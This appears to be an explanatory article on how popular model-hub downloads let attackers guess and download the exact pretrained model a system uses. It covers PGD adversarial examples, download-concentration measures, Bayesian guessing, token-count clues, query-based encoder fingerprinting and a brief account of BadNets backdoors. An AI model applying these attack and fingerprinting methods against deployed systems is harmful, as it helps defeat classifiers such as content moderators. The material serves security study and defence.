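# Concentrated downloads of pretrained models and the risk that an attacker can guess which model a system uses

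## Model hubs and what an attacker gains from knowing the model

A pretrained model is a machine-learning model that one organisation has trained on a large body of data and that others download to use or adapt. They usually get it from a model hub, a site or service that supplies models by name. The company Hugging Face runs the best-known hub. Reusing models saves a great deal of money and labour, but it also means that many unrelated systems contain the same model. An attacker who wants to deceive one of those systems can download that model, study it and prepare an attack before touching the system itself. The seriousness of this risk depends partly on whether the attacker can work out which model to download, which is easier when a few models account for much of the use.

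### Encoders, heads and three ways to use a download

A hub mainly distributes files of weights, the numbers that determine what a model computes. According to *New Emerged Security and Privacy of Pre-trained Model* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), the model's owner starts from random weights and adjusts them on a large dataset, usually for weeks or months, until the model has learned something general about the data.

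The bulk of such a model is often an encoder, or backbone, which turns an input, such as a photograph, into a list of numbers called features. A much smaller part on top of the encoder, called the head, converts the features into an answer, for instance by assigning the photograph to one of ten classes. People who download an encoder for their own task generally use it in one of three ways.

Zero-shot use takes the least work because it involves no further training. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, has one encoder for images and another for text, and both produce features in the same space. The user writes a few candidate descriptions, such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog", and the system picks the one whose features are closest to the image's. These descriptions replace a classification head. Hugging Face demonstrates this method in a few lines of code.

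A user who has some labelled examples can instead freeze the encoder's weights and train only a head. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) includes an experiment of this kind with DINOv3-7B, an image encoder with about seven billion parameters. The encoder produced 4,096 features for each X-ray, and the researchers trained a head of roughly 2.1 million parameters to turn them into diagnostic labels. The head therefore contains about 0.03 per cent of the classifier's parameters, and the rest are in the downloaded encoder.

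In fine-tuning, the user continues to train the downloaded model on data for the new task, which changes its weights. Yang and colleagues distinguish full fine-tuning, which updates every layer, from partial fine-tuning, which updates some layers and freezes the rest. They consider partial fine-tuning more practical as models grow. Changes to the encoder's weights matter most to an attacker, because the public file then no longer matches the one in the system.

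### How a hub delivers a model

In Hugging Face's Transformers library, a program loads a model by passing its name to the function `from_pretrained()`. Hugging Face's *Loading models* distinguishes an architecture, which is the arrangement of a model's layers, from a checkpoint, which is a particular set of weights for that architecture. For example, `google-bert/bert-base-uncased` is a checkpoint for the architecture of BERT, a language model from Google. The name passed to `from_pretrained()` identifies a checkpoint, and the function fetches its weights and configuration from the hub.

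Publishers sometimes update their models, so a model's name doesn't permanently identify one set of weights. The user can also specify a revision, which may be a branch, a tag or a commit hash (the identifier of one recorded state of the files). According to a reply in the forum thread *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained*, the library resolves any of these to one exact, immutable commit. An attacker whose request resolves to the same commit as a product operator's therefore receives identical weights.

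PyTorch Hub, part of the programming framework PyTorch, works in much the same way. According to PyTorch's *torch.hub* (2025), the user names a repository and a model, and may add a branch or tag. Otherwise the loader uses the repository's default branch. The weights are either stored in the repository or downloaded from a fixed web address. The file name may contain the first digits of a cryptographic hash of the contents, and the loader can check the download against those digits, but doesn't by default.

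Both calls require the user to name a model. As of 2026, some more convenient tools still do not. Hugging Face's *Quickstart* presents a class called Pipeline as the easiest way to run a pretrained model. The user picks a task, and Pipeline downloads a default model unless the user names one. Hugging Face's *Pipeline* confirms that each task has a default. The defaults are public because they are in the library's source code, and a contributor to the forum thread *Default models for pipeline tasks* posted a few lines of code that print the list. Hugging Face's *Transformers.js*, the JavaScript version, also runs sentiment analysis with no model named. Specialist libraries have defaults too, including DeepForest, a package that finds tree crowns in images. The loader in its *How do I load a pretrained model from Hugging Face?* uses `weecology/deepforest-tree` if the user doesn't name a model.

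The Transformers library has printed a warning against relying on a default model in production, and a careful developer will choose a model deliberately. But if a developer relied on the default, an attacker who knows the task and the library can easily guess the model.

### Adversarial examples and the value of the weights

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls this attack evasion. The attacker alters an input so that the model gets it wrong, without changing the model itself. The altered input, called an adversarial example, is usually close to the original, often so close that a person sees no difference.

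Researchers define "close" precisely with a perturbation budget. For images, the most common budget is the l-infinity limit, written ε, which caps the change to any single number in the image. Digital images store each colour value of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of ε = 16/255 lets the attacker move every value up or down by at most 16 steps. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such values, and the attacker may change all of them. Random changes of that size do little harm, so the attacker has to choose changes that all push the model's output in the same direction.

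How easily an attacker can compromise a system depends on what the attacker knows about it. NIST distinguishes white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker knows little or nothing and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. Grey-box attacks fall between the two, as when an attacker knows a system's encoder but not its head.

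With the weights in hand, the standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step of it as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x^t$ the image after $t$ steps, $y$ the correct label and $\theta$ the weights. The loss $L$ measures how wrong the model's output is. Its gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows, for each value in the image, whether raising that value would increase or decrease the loss. The attacker uses only the sign of each gradient entry and moves each value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then brings any value outside the budget $\mathcal{S}$ back within it.

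Suppose the budget is 16 and the step is 4. A value that was 100 in the original image may then range from 84 to 116. After several steps it is 114, and according to the gradient, raising it would increase the loss. Adding 4 gives 118, which is out of bounds, so the projection returns it to 116. Another value began at 200 and is now 192, and lowering it would increase the loss. Subtracting 4 gives 188, which is above the lower limit of 184, so it stays at 188. The attacker updates every value in the image this way at once, then recomputes the gradient and repeats.

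*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) reports that strong PGD attacks can take up to thousands of iterations when the aim is to measure a model's robustness accurately. But the starting point has little effect on the result. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses, which led them to conjecture that no other method relying on gradients alone would do much better.

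Every step of PGD requires the gradient, and computing the gradient exactly requires the model's weights. An attacker who knows which model a system uses and has a copy of it can therefore compute the whole attack before contacting the system. Without the weights, an attacker can estimate the gradient by sending the target many slightly different inputs and observing the outputs. NIST notes that recent attacks of this kind typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, but the attacker must have access to the system, and its operator has a chance to notice or limit the traffic. An attacker can also compute the attack on a different model, called a surrogate, and hope that the result fools the target too. These transfer attacks tend to be weaker. Mądry and colleagues trained a classifier of small photographs specifically to withstand attack, and it kept an accuracy of 64 per cent against transfer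 attacks but only 46 per cent against attackers who had its weights.

### From popularity to near white-box access

White-box attacks long had the air of a laboratory exercise, since a company does not ordinarily give its model to its adversaries. Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models*, argue that for systems built on public models this comfort is misplaced. The three work at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, and their subject is image encoders such as CLIP and DINOv2. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

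1. Training such a model takes web-scale data and clusters of hundreds of processors, so few organisations can do it.
2. Those organisations share their models through central platforms, above all Hugging Face and torch.hub.
3. Hugging Face publishes download counts, and a few models are far more popular than the rest.
4. An attacker can therefore make an accurate guess at the exact model that a target uses.
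5. If the guess is right, the attacker can download the same weights and compute gradients on them, which comes near to white-box access.

An attacker who guesses the wrong model may still succeed. The most popular models came from two sources, OpenAI and the non-profit LAION, and both used standard variants of one architecture, the vision transformer. This similarity probably helps an attack on one model work on another. The attacker can also prepare an input against several popular models at once.

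The first two steps are observations about the industry and are hard to dispute for the largest models. The third is based on the ten most downloaded models for one task, zero-shot image classification, on a single day in June 2023. The argument depends most on the fourth step, which has the least support. Inkawhich and colleagues call an accurate guess "feasible", and they simulated good and bad guesses to compare the results, but they did not try to identify the model inside any system in use. A popular model is a better guess than an obscure one, but the argument does not establish how much better for a given target.

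Inkawhich and colleagues use "whitebox" for any case in which the attacker has guessed the model correctly and can compute gradients on it. By NIST's stricter definition their attack is grey-box, because the attacker has the encoder but not necessarily the head, the full list of classes or the training data for the task. They work around these gaps by attacking the features. One of their attacks alters an image until its features are as unlike the original's as the budget allows (16/255 by default), so any head the target uses receives misleading input. Because this attack requires no knowledge of the classes, "near" white-box is a fair description of the fifth step.

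All of this assumes that the deployed encoder is identical to the public file. Inkawhich and colleagues explicitly assume that the target has not fine-tuned the model and uses it zero-shot or with a trained head. They contrast this with earlier work by Ban and Dong, who studied targets that do fine-tune but assumed the attacker knew for certain which model the target started from. Any change the developer makes to the encoder's weights, however small, breaks the assumption, although an attack may still work. Fine-tuning by the publisher before upload does not break it. A fine-tuned sentiment classifier downloaded from a hub is as exposed as a raw encoder if the developer uses it unchanged.

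Developers of encoders have continued to promote frozen use since 2023. *DINOv3* (2025) reports state-of-the-art results on a wide range of visual tasks "with no fine-tuning of the image encoder". In *Benchmarking DINOv3 for Multi-Task Stroke Analysis on Non-Contrast CT* (2025), researchers working with brain scans kept the encoder frozen throughout and trained only light heads. Both are research projects, so they show that the practice is respectable and convenient, but not how common it is in deployed systems.

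### Tampering with a hosted model is a different risk

An older concern about model hubs is sabotage. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) showed that a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor in a model, so that it performs well on ordinary inputs but misbehaves when a secret trigger appears, such as a sticker on a stop sign. They also examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular repository of pretrained models, which held 39. Anyone could edit the wiki page that listed the models and link to an altered copy. One model's published hash did not match its file, and none of its 24 comments mentioned this; 22 entries had no hash. Gu and colleagues recommended trusted sources and digital signatures, which help against substituted files but not against the attacker Inkawhich and colleagues describe, who exploits the ordinary weaknesses of an unaltered model. A valid signature may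 even help that attacker by confirming that they have the same file the target downloaded.

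## How concentrated downloads are

The chart that Inkawhich and colleagues relied on covers one task on one day in June 2023. Later studies, which cover all of Hugging Face over several years, found that no model dominates the hub as a whole. However, a few models can account for almost all downloads for a single task.

### Measures of concentration

A model's download share is its downloads divided by all downloads, either on a whole hub or for one task. The top-k share is the combined share of the k most downloaded models. If developers of target systems choose models in proportion to downloads, the top-k share is also the chance that an attacker's list of those k models includes the one a target system uses.

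Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of squared market shares:

$$\mathrm{HHI} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^2$$

Here $s_i$ is model $i$'s share of downloads and $n$ is the number of models. The index ranges from near 0, when many models have equal shares, to 1, when one model accounts for all downloads. It equals the probability that two downloads picked at random are of the same model, and it cannot exceed the largest share. Its inverse, 1/HHI, is the number of equally popular models that would produce the same concentration.

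The Gini coefficient measures inequality across all the models, including those that hardly anyone uses:

$$G = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} |s_i - s_j|$$

It is 0 when all shares are equal and approaches 1 when a single model out of very many has all the downloads.

Suppose a small hub has five models, with shares of 50, 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent. The top-2 share is 70 per cent. The HHI is 0.25 + 0.04 + 0.0225 + 0.01 + 0.0025 = 0.325, about the same as for three equally popular models. The Gini coefficient is 0.4. If developers then upload five more models that nobody downloads, the HHI remains 0.325, but the Gini coefficient rises to 0.7. A hub with millions of neglected uploads will therefore have a high Gini coefficient however downloads are divided among its popular models. An attacker has little interest in the neglected models, so the HHI and the top-k share are more useful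 here.

### The whole hub from 2020 to 2025

The longest record comes from *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), which uses Hugging Face's complete weekly download history from June 2020 to August 2025. Several of the researchers work at the company. They counted at most one download per user per day, so that scripts repeatedly downloading the same file would not inflate the figures, and excluded models with fewer than 200 total downloads. This left 851,000 of the 1.88 million models on Hugging Face. These accounted for 97.6 per cent of all downloads, or about 2.2 billion (the paper's introduction gives 1.7 billion).

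Longpre and colleagues took the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks. Because many models reappeared from week to week, the sample contained 2,875 different models, which together had 49.6 per cent of downloads. Hugging Face (2026), in its spring review of the hub, attributes the same 49.6 per cent to the 200 most downloaded models. This looks like a misreading of the weekly sampling, and it makes the hub seem far more concentrated than the original study does.

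Raw download counts favour models from before 2023. Longpre and colleagues attribute this to outdated software that keeps loading models without any meaningful use of them, so for most of their results they counted a download only if it happened within a year of the model's creation. With this filter, the most popular models of all time are `adetailer` and Google's `bert-base-uncased`, with 2.9 per cent of downloads each. OpenAI's `clip-vit-large-patch14`, an image encoder of the kind Inkawhich and colleagues attacked, has 2.1 per cent. The top ten together have about 16 per cent. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the language model DeepSeek-R1 leads with 2.8 per cent.

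The filter is better suited to studying trends than to estimating exposure to attack. A company that built a product on a 2021 encoder and still loads it every day is a target, but the filter excludes its downloads. The share of old encoders in working systems could therefore be well above the filtered figure.

Concentration has changed a great deal over the period. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had between 40 and 60 per cent of downloads, and the top 100 developers had over 90 per cent. Longpre and colleagues report two HHIs for 2021, around 0.3 and 0.6, one for nations and one for developers. The 0.6 is probably for nations, because a developer HHI that high would require one developer to have at least 60 per cent of downloads.

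Stable Diffusion, an openly released image generator, came out in 2022, and thousands of hobbyists adapted it and uploaded the results. The share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 rose from 20 per cent to more than 50 per cent, and concentration fell steeply, especially in early 2024. In 2025 concentration began to rise again across models, developers and nations. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen (Alibaba's model family) accounted for 14 per cent of downloads of models less than a year old.

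### Concentration within one task

A model's share of all downloads on the hub understates an attacker's chance of guessing correctly, because the total includes models that could not do the target's job. An attacker who knows what a system does can ignore downloads for other tasks. If the system classifies sentiment, for example, it might use BERT but would not use a speech recogniser.

The clearest evidence is on text classification, which includes tasks such as rating the sentiment of a review or detecting the language of a message. For *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) collected the models that Hugging Face listed for text classification on 12 January 2024 and each model's downloads over the previous month. They count 45,588 models in their analysis of downloads and 45,688 elsewhere. The top 20 models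 had 72,967,027 downloads, or 86.10 per cent of the total. The top 46, about one model in a thousand, had 94.85 per cent. More than 60 per cent of the models had no downloads that month.

Even in text classification, no single model had most of the downloads. The leader, a sentiment classifier for tweets from the research group CardiffNLP, had 8.6 million, or about 10 per cent, so the HHI was no higher than about 0.10. That suggests a fairly competitive market, but just twenty models accounted for 86 per cent of downloads. An attacker who guessed a single model would usually be wrong, but would have a much better chance by preparing for all twenty.

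Qin and colleagues used the monthly counts that Hugging Face publishes, without the filters that Longpre and colleagues applied, so the difference in counting methods could explain some of the contrast with the hub-wide figures. A newer snapshot suggests that most of the contrast has another cause. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* examined the 3,000 most downloaded models on the hub on 9 July 2026. The most downloaded, `sentence-transformers/all-MiniLM-L6-v2`, which turns sentences into features, had 9.1 per cent of the sample's downloads, three times the highest share under the filtered method. But the top ten had only 24.8 per cent and the top 100 had 53.4 per cent, still far below the share that 20 models had in text classification.

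The June 2023 chart is now mainly of historical interest, as it dates from about the time when image encoders were most prominent on the hub. According to Longpre and colleagues, models that turn images into features or labels made up 0.2 per cent of downloads up to 2022, 14.8 per cent in 2023 and 6.6 per cent in 2025. Some image models are still extremely popular. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed 1.86 million models and found that the most downloaded was `Falconsai/nsfw_image_detection`, a classifier that detects explicit images. They suggest that people use it for content moderation, where some of the users being moderated have an obvious reason to want it to fail.

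### Similar architectures

Two systems can contain different models and still share weaknesses, for instance because the models have the same architecture or come from the same organisation. The architectures on the hub have become much more varied. Longpre and colleagues labelled the models in their sample of 2,875 by type and weighted each by its downloads:

| Architecture | Share up to 2022 | Share in 2025 |
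|---|---:|---:|
| Text encoder only (such as BERT) | 76.8% | 32.8% |
| Text decoder only (such as Llama) | 8.1% | 20.8% |
| Text encoder and decoder | 11.8% | 4.8% |
| Diffusion network (such as Stable Diffusion) | 0.1% | 19.5% |
| Speech transformer | 0.8% | 7.7% |

The sum of the squares of these shares fell from about 0.61 in the earlier period to about 0.20 in 2025. Much of the drop reflects a change in what people use the hub for. Encoders classify and search text, decoders write it, and diffusion networks mostly make images, so growth in one type does not necessarily diversify the models available for another task.

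Qin and colleagues listed the ten models that developers of text classifiers most often fine-tuned. Nine have BERT or its close relative RoBERTa in their names, and the tenth, Microsoft's MiniLM, is a compressed model of the same general type. These ten accounted for 30.93 per cent of all the cases of reuse the researchers identified.

A model can be the basis of many systems without ranking near the top for downloads. MiniLM ranked fifth for reuse, with 32 derivatives, but 133rd for downloads, with 12,363 in the month. This can happen because someone who fine-tunes a model may download it only once.

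### Training organisations and repackagers

Models uploaded by companies accounted for 69.2 per cent of downloads in the sample up to 2022 and 37.0 per cent in 2025, while the share for models uploaded by individual users rose from 16.5 to 38.7 per cent. Many of those users distribute altered or converted versions of models that large firms trained, so these shares overstate the shift away from those firms' models.

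Longpre and colleagues describe intermediaries that mainly repackage existing models. Some convert a model into the file format needed by a particular program. Others quantise it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory. The largest intermediary, lmstudio-community, had 16.4 per cent of downloads of models less than a year old, more than any organisation that trains its own models. Together with comfy and mlx-community, it had over 22 per cent. At least four of the ten most popular recent models have names that identify them as conversions, including a version of OpenAI's CLIP in the ONNX format and a quantised version of Meta's Llama.

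Longpre and colleagues therefore also calculated shares by crediting each download of an adapted model to the base model and its developer. This can change the shares considerably. In the invented hub with shares of 50, 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent, suppose the three smallest models are repackaged copies of the most downloaded one. Crediting their downloads to that model raises its share to 80 per cent, leaves the second model with 20 per cent, and increases the HHI from 0.325 to 0.68.

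The main trend on the real hub holds under this method, because the rise in the share of developers outside the top 20, from 20 to over 50 per cent, was already calculated by crediting base models. But the method does change who appears important. Germany has 0.4 per cent of downloads when recent models are ranked by uploader, but becomes a prominent contributor when base models receive the credit. A likely reason is that FLUX.1-dev, an image generator from the German company Black Forest Labs, had more direct derivatives than any other model that Laufer and colleagues recorded.

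The best way to count downloads when assessing an attacker's chances depends on what the intermediary did to the model. Changing the file format can leave the weights unchanged, so the original still matches exactly. Quantisation alters every weight slightly, and fine-tuning can alter them a good deal. Crediting downloads to the base model therefore gives a rough upper limit on how many share essentially the same weights, while counting each repository separately treats even identical copies as different models. The repackaged file is usually public too, so an attacker can download it just as easily.

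### The market in 2026

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) has the most detailed recent download figures for models that generate text. It covers about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT and excludes encoders and image generators. Qwen overtook Llama in September 2025, and by March 2026 it had 942.1 million cumulative downloads against Llama's 476.0 million. The report gives the total for all tracked models as 2.04 billion in one place and over 3 billion in another. The lower figure matches its regional totals and gives Qwen about 46 per cent of downloads and Llama 23 per cent. Those two shares alone give an HHI of about 0.27, so downloads of open language models had become quite concentrated by training organisation.

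Qwen's share of recent downloads is even larger. In February 2026 its models were downloaded 153.6 million times, more than twice the 71.2 million for eight other leading developers combined. February was somewhat unusual because Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that month, but Qwen also had more downloads than eight rivals combined in December. Qwen was the base for 69 per cent of new fine-tuned and adapted language models in February, up from 1 per cent in January 2024.

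One organisation's dominance still leaves an attacker with many models to choose from. Qwen3 alone comes in 66 versions. Lambert and Brand list the ten most downloaded language models in each size class as of 23 May 2026, and their counts show how far the leader is ahead in each:

| Parameters | Most downloaded model | Downloads | Share of the top ten's downloads |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Under 1 billion | Qwen3-0.6B | 108.0 million | 36% |
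| 1–5 billion | Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | 206.8 million | 24% |
| 7–9 billion | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 152.4 million | 23% |
| 10–50 billion | gpt-oss-20b | 68.3 million | 25% |
| 50–100 billion | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 21.6 million | 25% |
| 100–250 billion | gpt-oss-120b | 37.8 million | 48% |
| Over 250 billion | DeepSeek-R1 | 24.8 million | 21% |

These percentages count only the ten most downloaded models in each size class, so they overstate the top model's share of the whole class. In most classes, the top model has about a quarter of the top ten's downloads. The exception is the class from 100 to 250 billion parameters, where OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has almost half and the second most downloaded model has only 6.1 million downloads.

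Popular models also tend to stay popular, so a list of the most downloaded ones does not go out of date quickly. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarises Hugging Face's own review of January to August, reports that no model from 2026 had reached the 25 most downloaded. Models with under a billion parameters had 83 per cent of all-time downloads, so the large language models that attract most of the attention are a small part of what people download.

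Repackagers remain important. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's count of derivatives in summer 2026, which put Qwen first with 151,448 and Google second with 82,506. Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantised models and versions prepared for fine-tuning, came third. Many of its models are based on Qwen.

### Large and small hubs

Hugging Face is by far the largest hub. *An Empirical Study of Artifacts and Security Risks in the Pre-trained Model* (Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, 2022) compared eight hubs, and *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) compared fifteen in July 2024. The table gives the number of models on some of these hubs. A dash means the earlier comparison did not include the hub.

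| Hub | 2022 | July 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hugging Face | 60,904 | 752,269 |
| Kaggle | – | 5,932 |
| ModelScope | – | 5,749 |
| Model Zoo | 1,211 | 3,245 |
| NVIDIA NGC | 450 | 759 |
| PyTorch Hub | 48 | 52 |

Hugging Face has kept growing. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counted 2.67 million public model repositories on 28 February 2026, and the analyst firm theCUBE Research gives 2.96 million for August.

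Hugging Face is larger than PyTorch Hub partly because anyone can upload a model to it, while PyTorch Hub restricts contributions. Jiang and colleagues call the first an open hub and the second a gated one. An attacker who knew that a system's model came from PyTorch Hub's catalogue could examine all 52 entries. That limit applies only to the catalogue, since the `torch.hub` loader also accepts models from other repositories.

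Most of the almost three million models on Hugging Face don't make an attacker's guess any harder, because hardly anyone uses them. According to theCUBE Research, 85.6 per cent have had fewer than 200 downloads ever, and 1.5 per cent of repositories account for 99.2 per cent of downloads. That 1.5 per cent is still about 44,000 repositories, so the attacker needs to know the task, or something else about the target, to reduce the list to a manageable length.

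### What download counts miss

All these figures count requests for files, but an attacker needs to know which models real systems use. Lambert and Brand explain that Hugging Face counts a download whenever a program requests a model's files from its servers. The number of requests can be much higher or much lower than the number of systems that use the model.

Automated testing inflates download counts. Many software projects run their tests after every change to the code, and a test that loads a model may download it again each time. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a program for running language models, whose tests automatically download OPT-125M, a small model that few people use. Developers prefer to test with small models because they load quickly, so small models' counts are inflated the most. Counting only one download per user per day reduces the inflation but does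 not remove it.

Caching makes download counts understate how much a model is used. A company can download a model once, store it on its own servers and use it for millions of customers. Lambert and Brand note that such a deployment may appear as a single download, and that cloud services also keep their own copies. A model used in one very large product can therefore look less popular than one used in a busy test suite.

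Hugging Face's download counts omit downloads from other channels. Alibaba also distributes Qwen through its own hub, ModelScope, and TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* reports that Alibaba's total for Qwen is about a third higher than the number Hugging Face recorded. The counts also exclude private deployments, models that customers use through a company's interface, and closed models, which nobody outside the developer can download. Longpre and colleagues cite an estimate by Nagle and Yue that closed models account for 80 per cent of use.

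Likes, the approval votes that users give on the site, agree only partly with downloads. Wu and colleagues compared likes with monthly downloads for 66,909 models and found a rank correlation of 0.36, where 1 would mean that both put the models in the same order. Neither measures deployment, so the correlation does not show which one better reflects how widely a model is deployed.

OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hosted language models and records how much text each one processes, provides a better check. Its data cover only the ten most used open models each month, and Longpre and colleagues rejected it as a general measure because its users and models are not typical. Lambert and Brand used it alongside downloads and found the same broad shift from American to Chinese models, which supports using download counts to track trends. For individual developers, the two sources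 can differ sharply. Meta's models had 37.4 per cent of OpenRouter's recorded use in January 2025 and none by August, though Llama was still second in cumulative downloads in March 2026. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash reached 27.2 per cent of recorded use in January 2026, a month after its release, without a comparable rise in its Hugging Face downloads.

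## How an attacker works out which model a target uses

Download counts give an attacker only a starting point for guessing which model a target uses. An attacker can also look for public information about the target and, if the target accepts queries, send it inputs that reveal which model it uses.

### Guessing from popularity

Let $p_i$ be the probability that a target uses model $i$. An attacker with one guess does best to name the most popular model. One who can prepare for $k$ models should take the $k$ most popular. The chances of success are

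$$P_1 = \max_i p_i, \qquad P_k = p_{(1)} + p_{(2)} + \dots + p_{(k)}$$

where $p_{(1)}$ is the largest of the probabilities, $p_{(2)}$ the next largest, and so on.

An attacker might instead guess at random in proportion to downloads. The chance of guessing model $i$ and being right is $p_i \times p_i$, so the overall success rate is the HHI, which is also the chance that two random downloads are of the same model. Always guessing the most downloaded model works at least as well.

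Suppose a hub has 200 million downloads a month, of which 10 million are of image classifiers. Its most popular model is a text encoder with 12 million downloads, or 6 per cent of the total. The image classifiers divide up like this:

| Model | Downloads | Share of the hub | Share of image classification |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 4.0 million | 2.00% | 40% |
| B | 2.5 million | 1.25% | 25% |
| C | 1.5 million | 0.75% | 15% |
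| 20 others, equally popular | 2.0 million | 1.00% | 20% |

An attacker who knows nothing about the target has the best chance by guessing the text encoder. That guess is right for 6 per cent of all systems but wrong for every image classifier. If the attacker knows that the target classifies images, the best guess is A, which is right 40 per cent of the time. Preparing for A, B and C raises the chance to 80 per cent. Each model's share is twenty times larger among image classifiers than among all downloads, because only one download in twenty is of an image classifier. The HHI for image classification is 0.247, so an attacker who guessed at random in proportion to the models' shares would be right about 25 per cent of the time.

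Downloads for real tasks can be less concentrated in the top model. Among the text classifiers that Qin and colleagues studied, the most popular had only about 10 per cent of downloads.

These calculations assume that a model's share of downloads equals its share of deployed systems. Automated testing and caching can make this assumption badly wrong. Errors in the ranking matter little to an attacker who prepares for every model on a list, but the list may omit a widely deployed model that has few recorded downloads. Download shares also leave out systems that contain no public model. If half of all image classifiers used private models, the chance that a guess of A is correct would fall from 40 to 20 per cent.

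### Public clues

Sometimes the developer has published the model's name. Public code may include the `from_pretrained()` call that loads the model, and a licence notice in an app's credits may name it. A job advertisement that asks for experience with a particular model family narrows the range of likely models.

Developers who upload a fine-tuned model often name its base model on the model card, the page that describes it. Hugging Face has a separate field for this, but Qin and colleagues found it mostly empty for text classifiers. They therefore also had ChatGPT extract the names from the cards' text, and it was correct for 97 of the 100 models they checked by hand. Using both sources, they identified a base for about 65 per cent of models. Of the chains they traced, 96 per cent contained only a base and one derivative.

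Other clues come from how a service handles its inputs. An image service's documentation usually gives the image size it accepts, which is a clue because some encoders come in versions for different sizes. Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Providers usually charge by the token, so the bill shows how many tokens the model split the text into.

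*Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) used billed token counts to expose a substituted model on OpenRouter. A provider billed 20, 43 and 24 tokens for three test messages to a model it sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Other providers of Llama 4 Maverick billed 15, 40 and 21 for the same messages, while Google's Gemma 4 31B produced counts of 20, 43 and 24. The provider's model also gave its name as Gemma 4 in two of three replies.

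Token counts are less useful on their own. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) tested them as a way to recognise model families. The method was perfect on the models used to develop it. On new models, it gave a usable measurement in only half of cases, and among those it detected only half of the true matches. Related models can share a vocabulary, and providers may add hidden text to each message, which raises the count. The same one-line question was billed as 1,247 tokens on Grok 4.7 and 12 on GPT-4o.

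Bayes' rule gives the right way to combine a clue with popularity:

$$P(i \mid \text{clue}) = \frac{p_i \, L_i}{\sum_j p_j \, L_j}$$

Here $L_i$ is the probability of seeing the clue if the target uses model $i$. Suppose the documentation for the image classifier in the example asks for images of 336 by 336 pixels. Model B was made for that size, while A and C take smaller images, and a few of the others also use 336 pixels. The attacker might estimate the probabilities as follows:

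| Model | Before the clue | Chance of the clue | Product | After the clue |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 40% | 5% | 0.0200 | 7% |
| B | 25% | 90% | 0.2250 | 83% |
| C | 15% | 5% | 0.0075 | 3% |
| 20 others | 20% | 10% | 0.0200 | 7% |

The products add up to 0.2725, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. One line of documentation has changed the best guess from A to B and roughly doubled the chance that the best guess is right. The attacker can repeat the calculation with another clue, starting from the last column. Multiplying in each new chance is valid only if the clues are independent once the model is known. For example, a second page that repeats the same image size adds almost no information.

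### Fingerprinting an image encoder

An attacker who can query the target can identify its model from the responses, a technique called fingerprinting. According to *AdaptPrint* (2026), a fingerprint comes from characteristics the model already has, unlike a watermark, which is usually added deliberately. Fingerprinting therefore needs no help from the model's developer.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning*, showed how to find the encoder inside an image classifier that returns only its top label. The attacker first downloads a set of candidate encoders, then does the following for each one:

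1. Choose an ordinary photograph $x$.
2. Start from a plain grey image and adjust its pixels until the candidate encoder $F$ gives it almost the same features as the photograph. In symbols, find the image $x'$ that minimises $\lVert F(x') - F(x) \rVert_2$. Chen and colleagues ran 30,000 steps of gradient descent. The result usually looks like an abstract pattern, nothing like the photograph.
3. Check that the candidate's own original classifier gives both images the same label, and discard the pair if it doesn't.
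4. Send both images to the target and record whether the labels match.

If the target contains $F$, its head gets nearly the same features from both images and will probably return the same label. With a different encoder, the abstract pattern usually produces different features from the photograph, so the labels are less likely to match. The attacker repeats this with many photographs and chooses the candidate with the highest proportion of matches. If no candidate reaches a set threshold (30 per cent for a target with ten classes), the attacker concludes that the encoder is not on the list.

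Chen and colleagues tested seven candidates against 126 classifiers, which they had made by putting three different heads on each encoder for each of six datasets. The encoders were frozen. Each pair takes two queries, and the attacker needs separate pairs for each candidate, so the total number of queries is two times seven times the number of pairs:

| Pairs per candidate | Queries to the target | Encoders identified |
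|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 14 | 50 of 126 (40%) |
| 5 | 70 | 106 of 126 (84%) |
| 10 | 140 | 120 of 126 (95%) |
| 20 | 280 | 123 of 126 (98%) |
| 50 | 700 | 126 of 126 (100%) |

The candidates included two versions of AlexNet, an early image model, trained by different organisations. The method told them apart, so it can distinguish weights as well as architectures. The attacker makes the image pairs offline and can reuse them on any number of targets.

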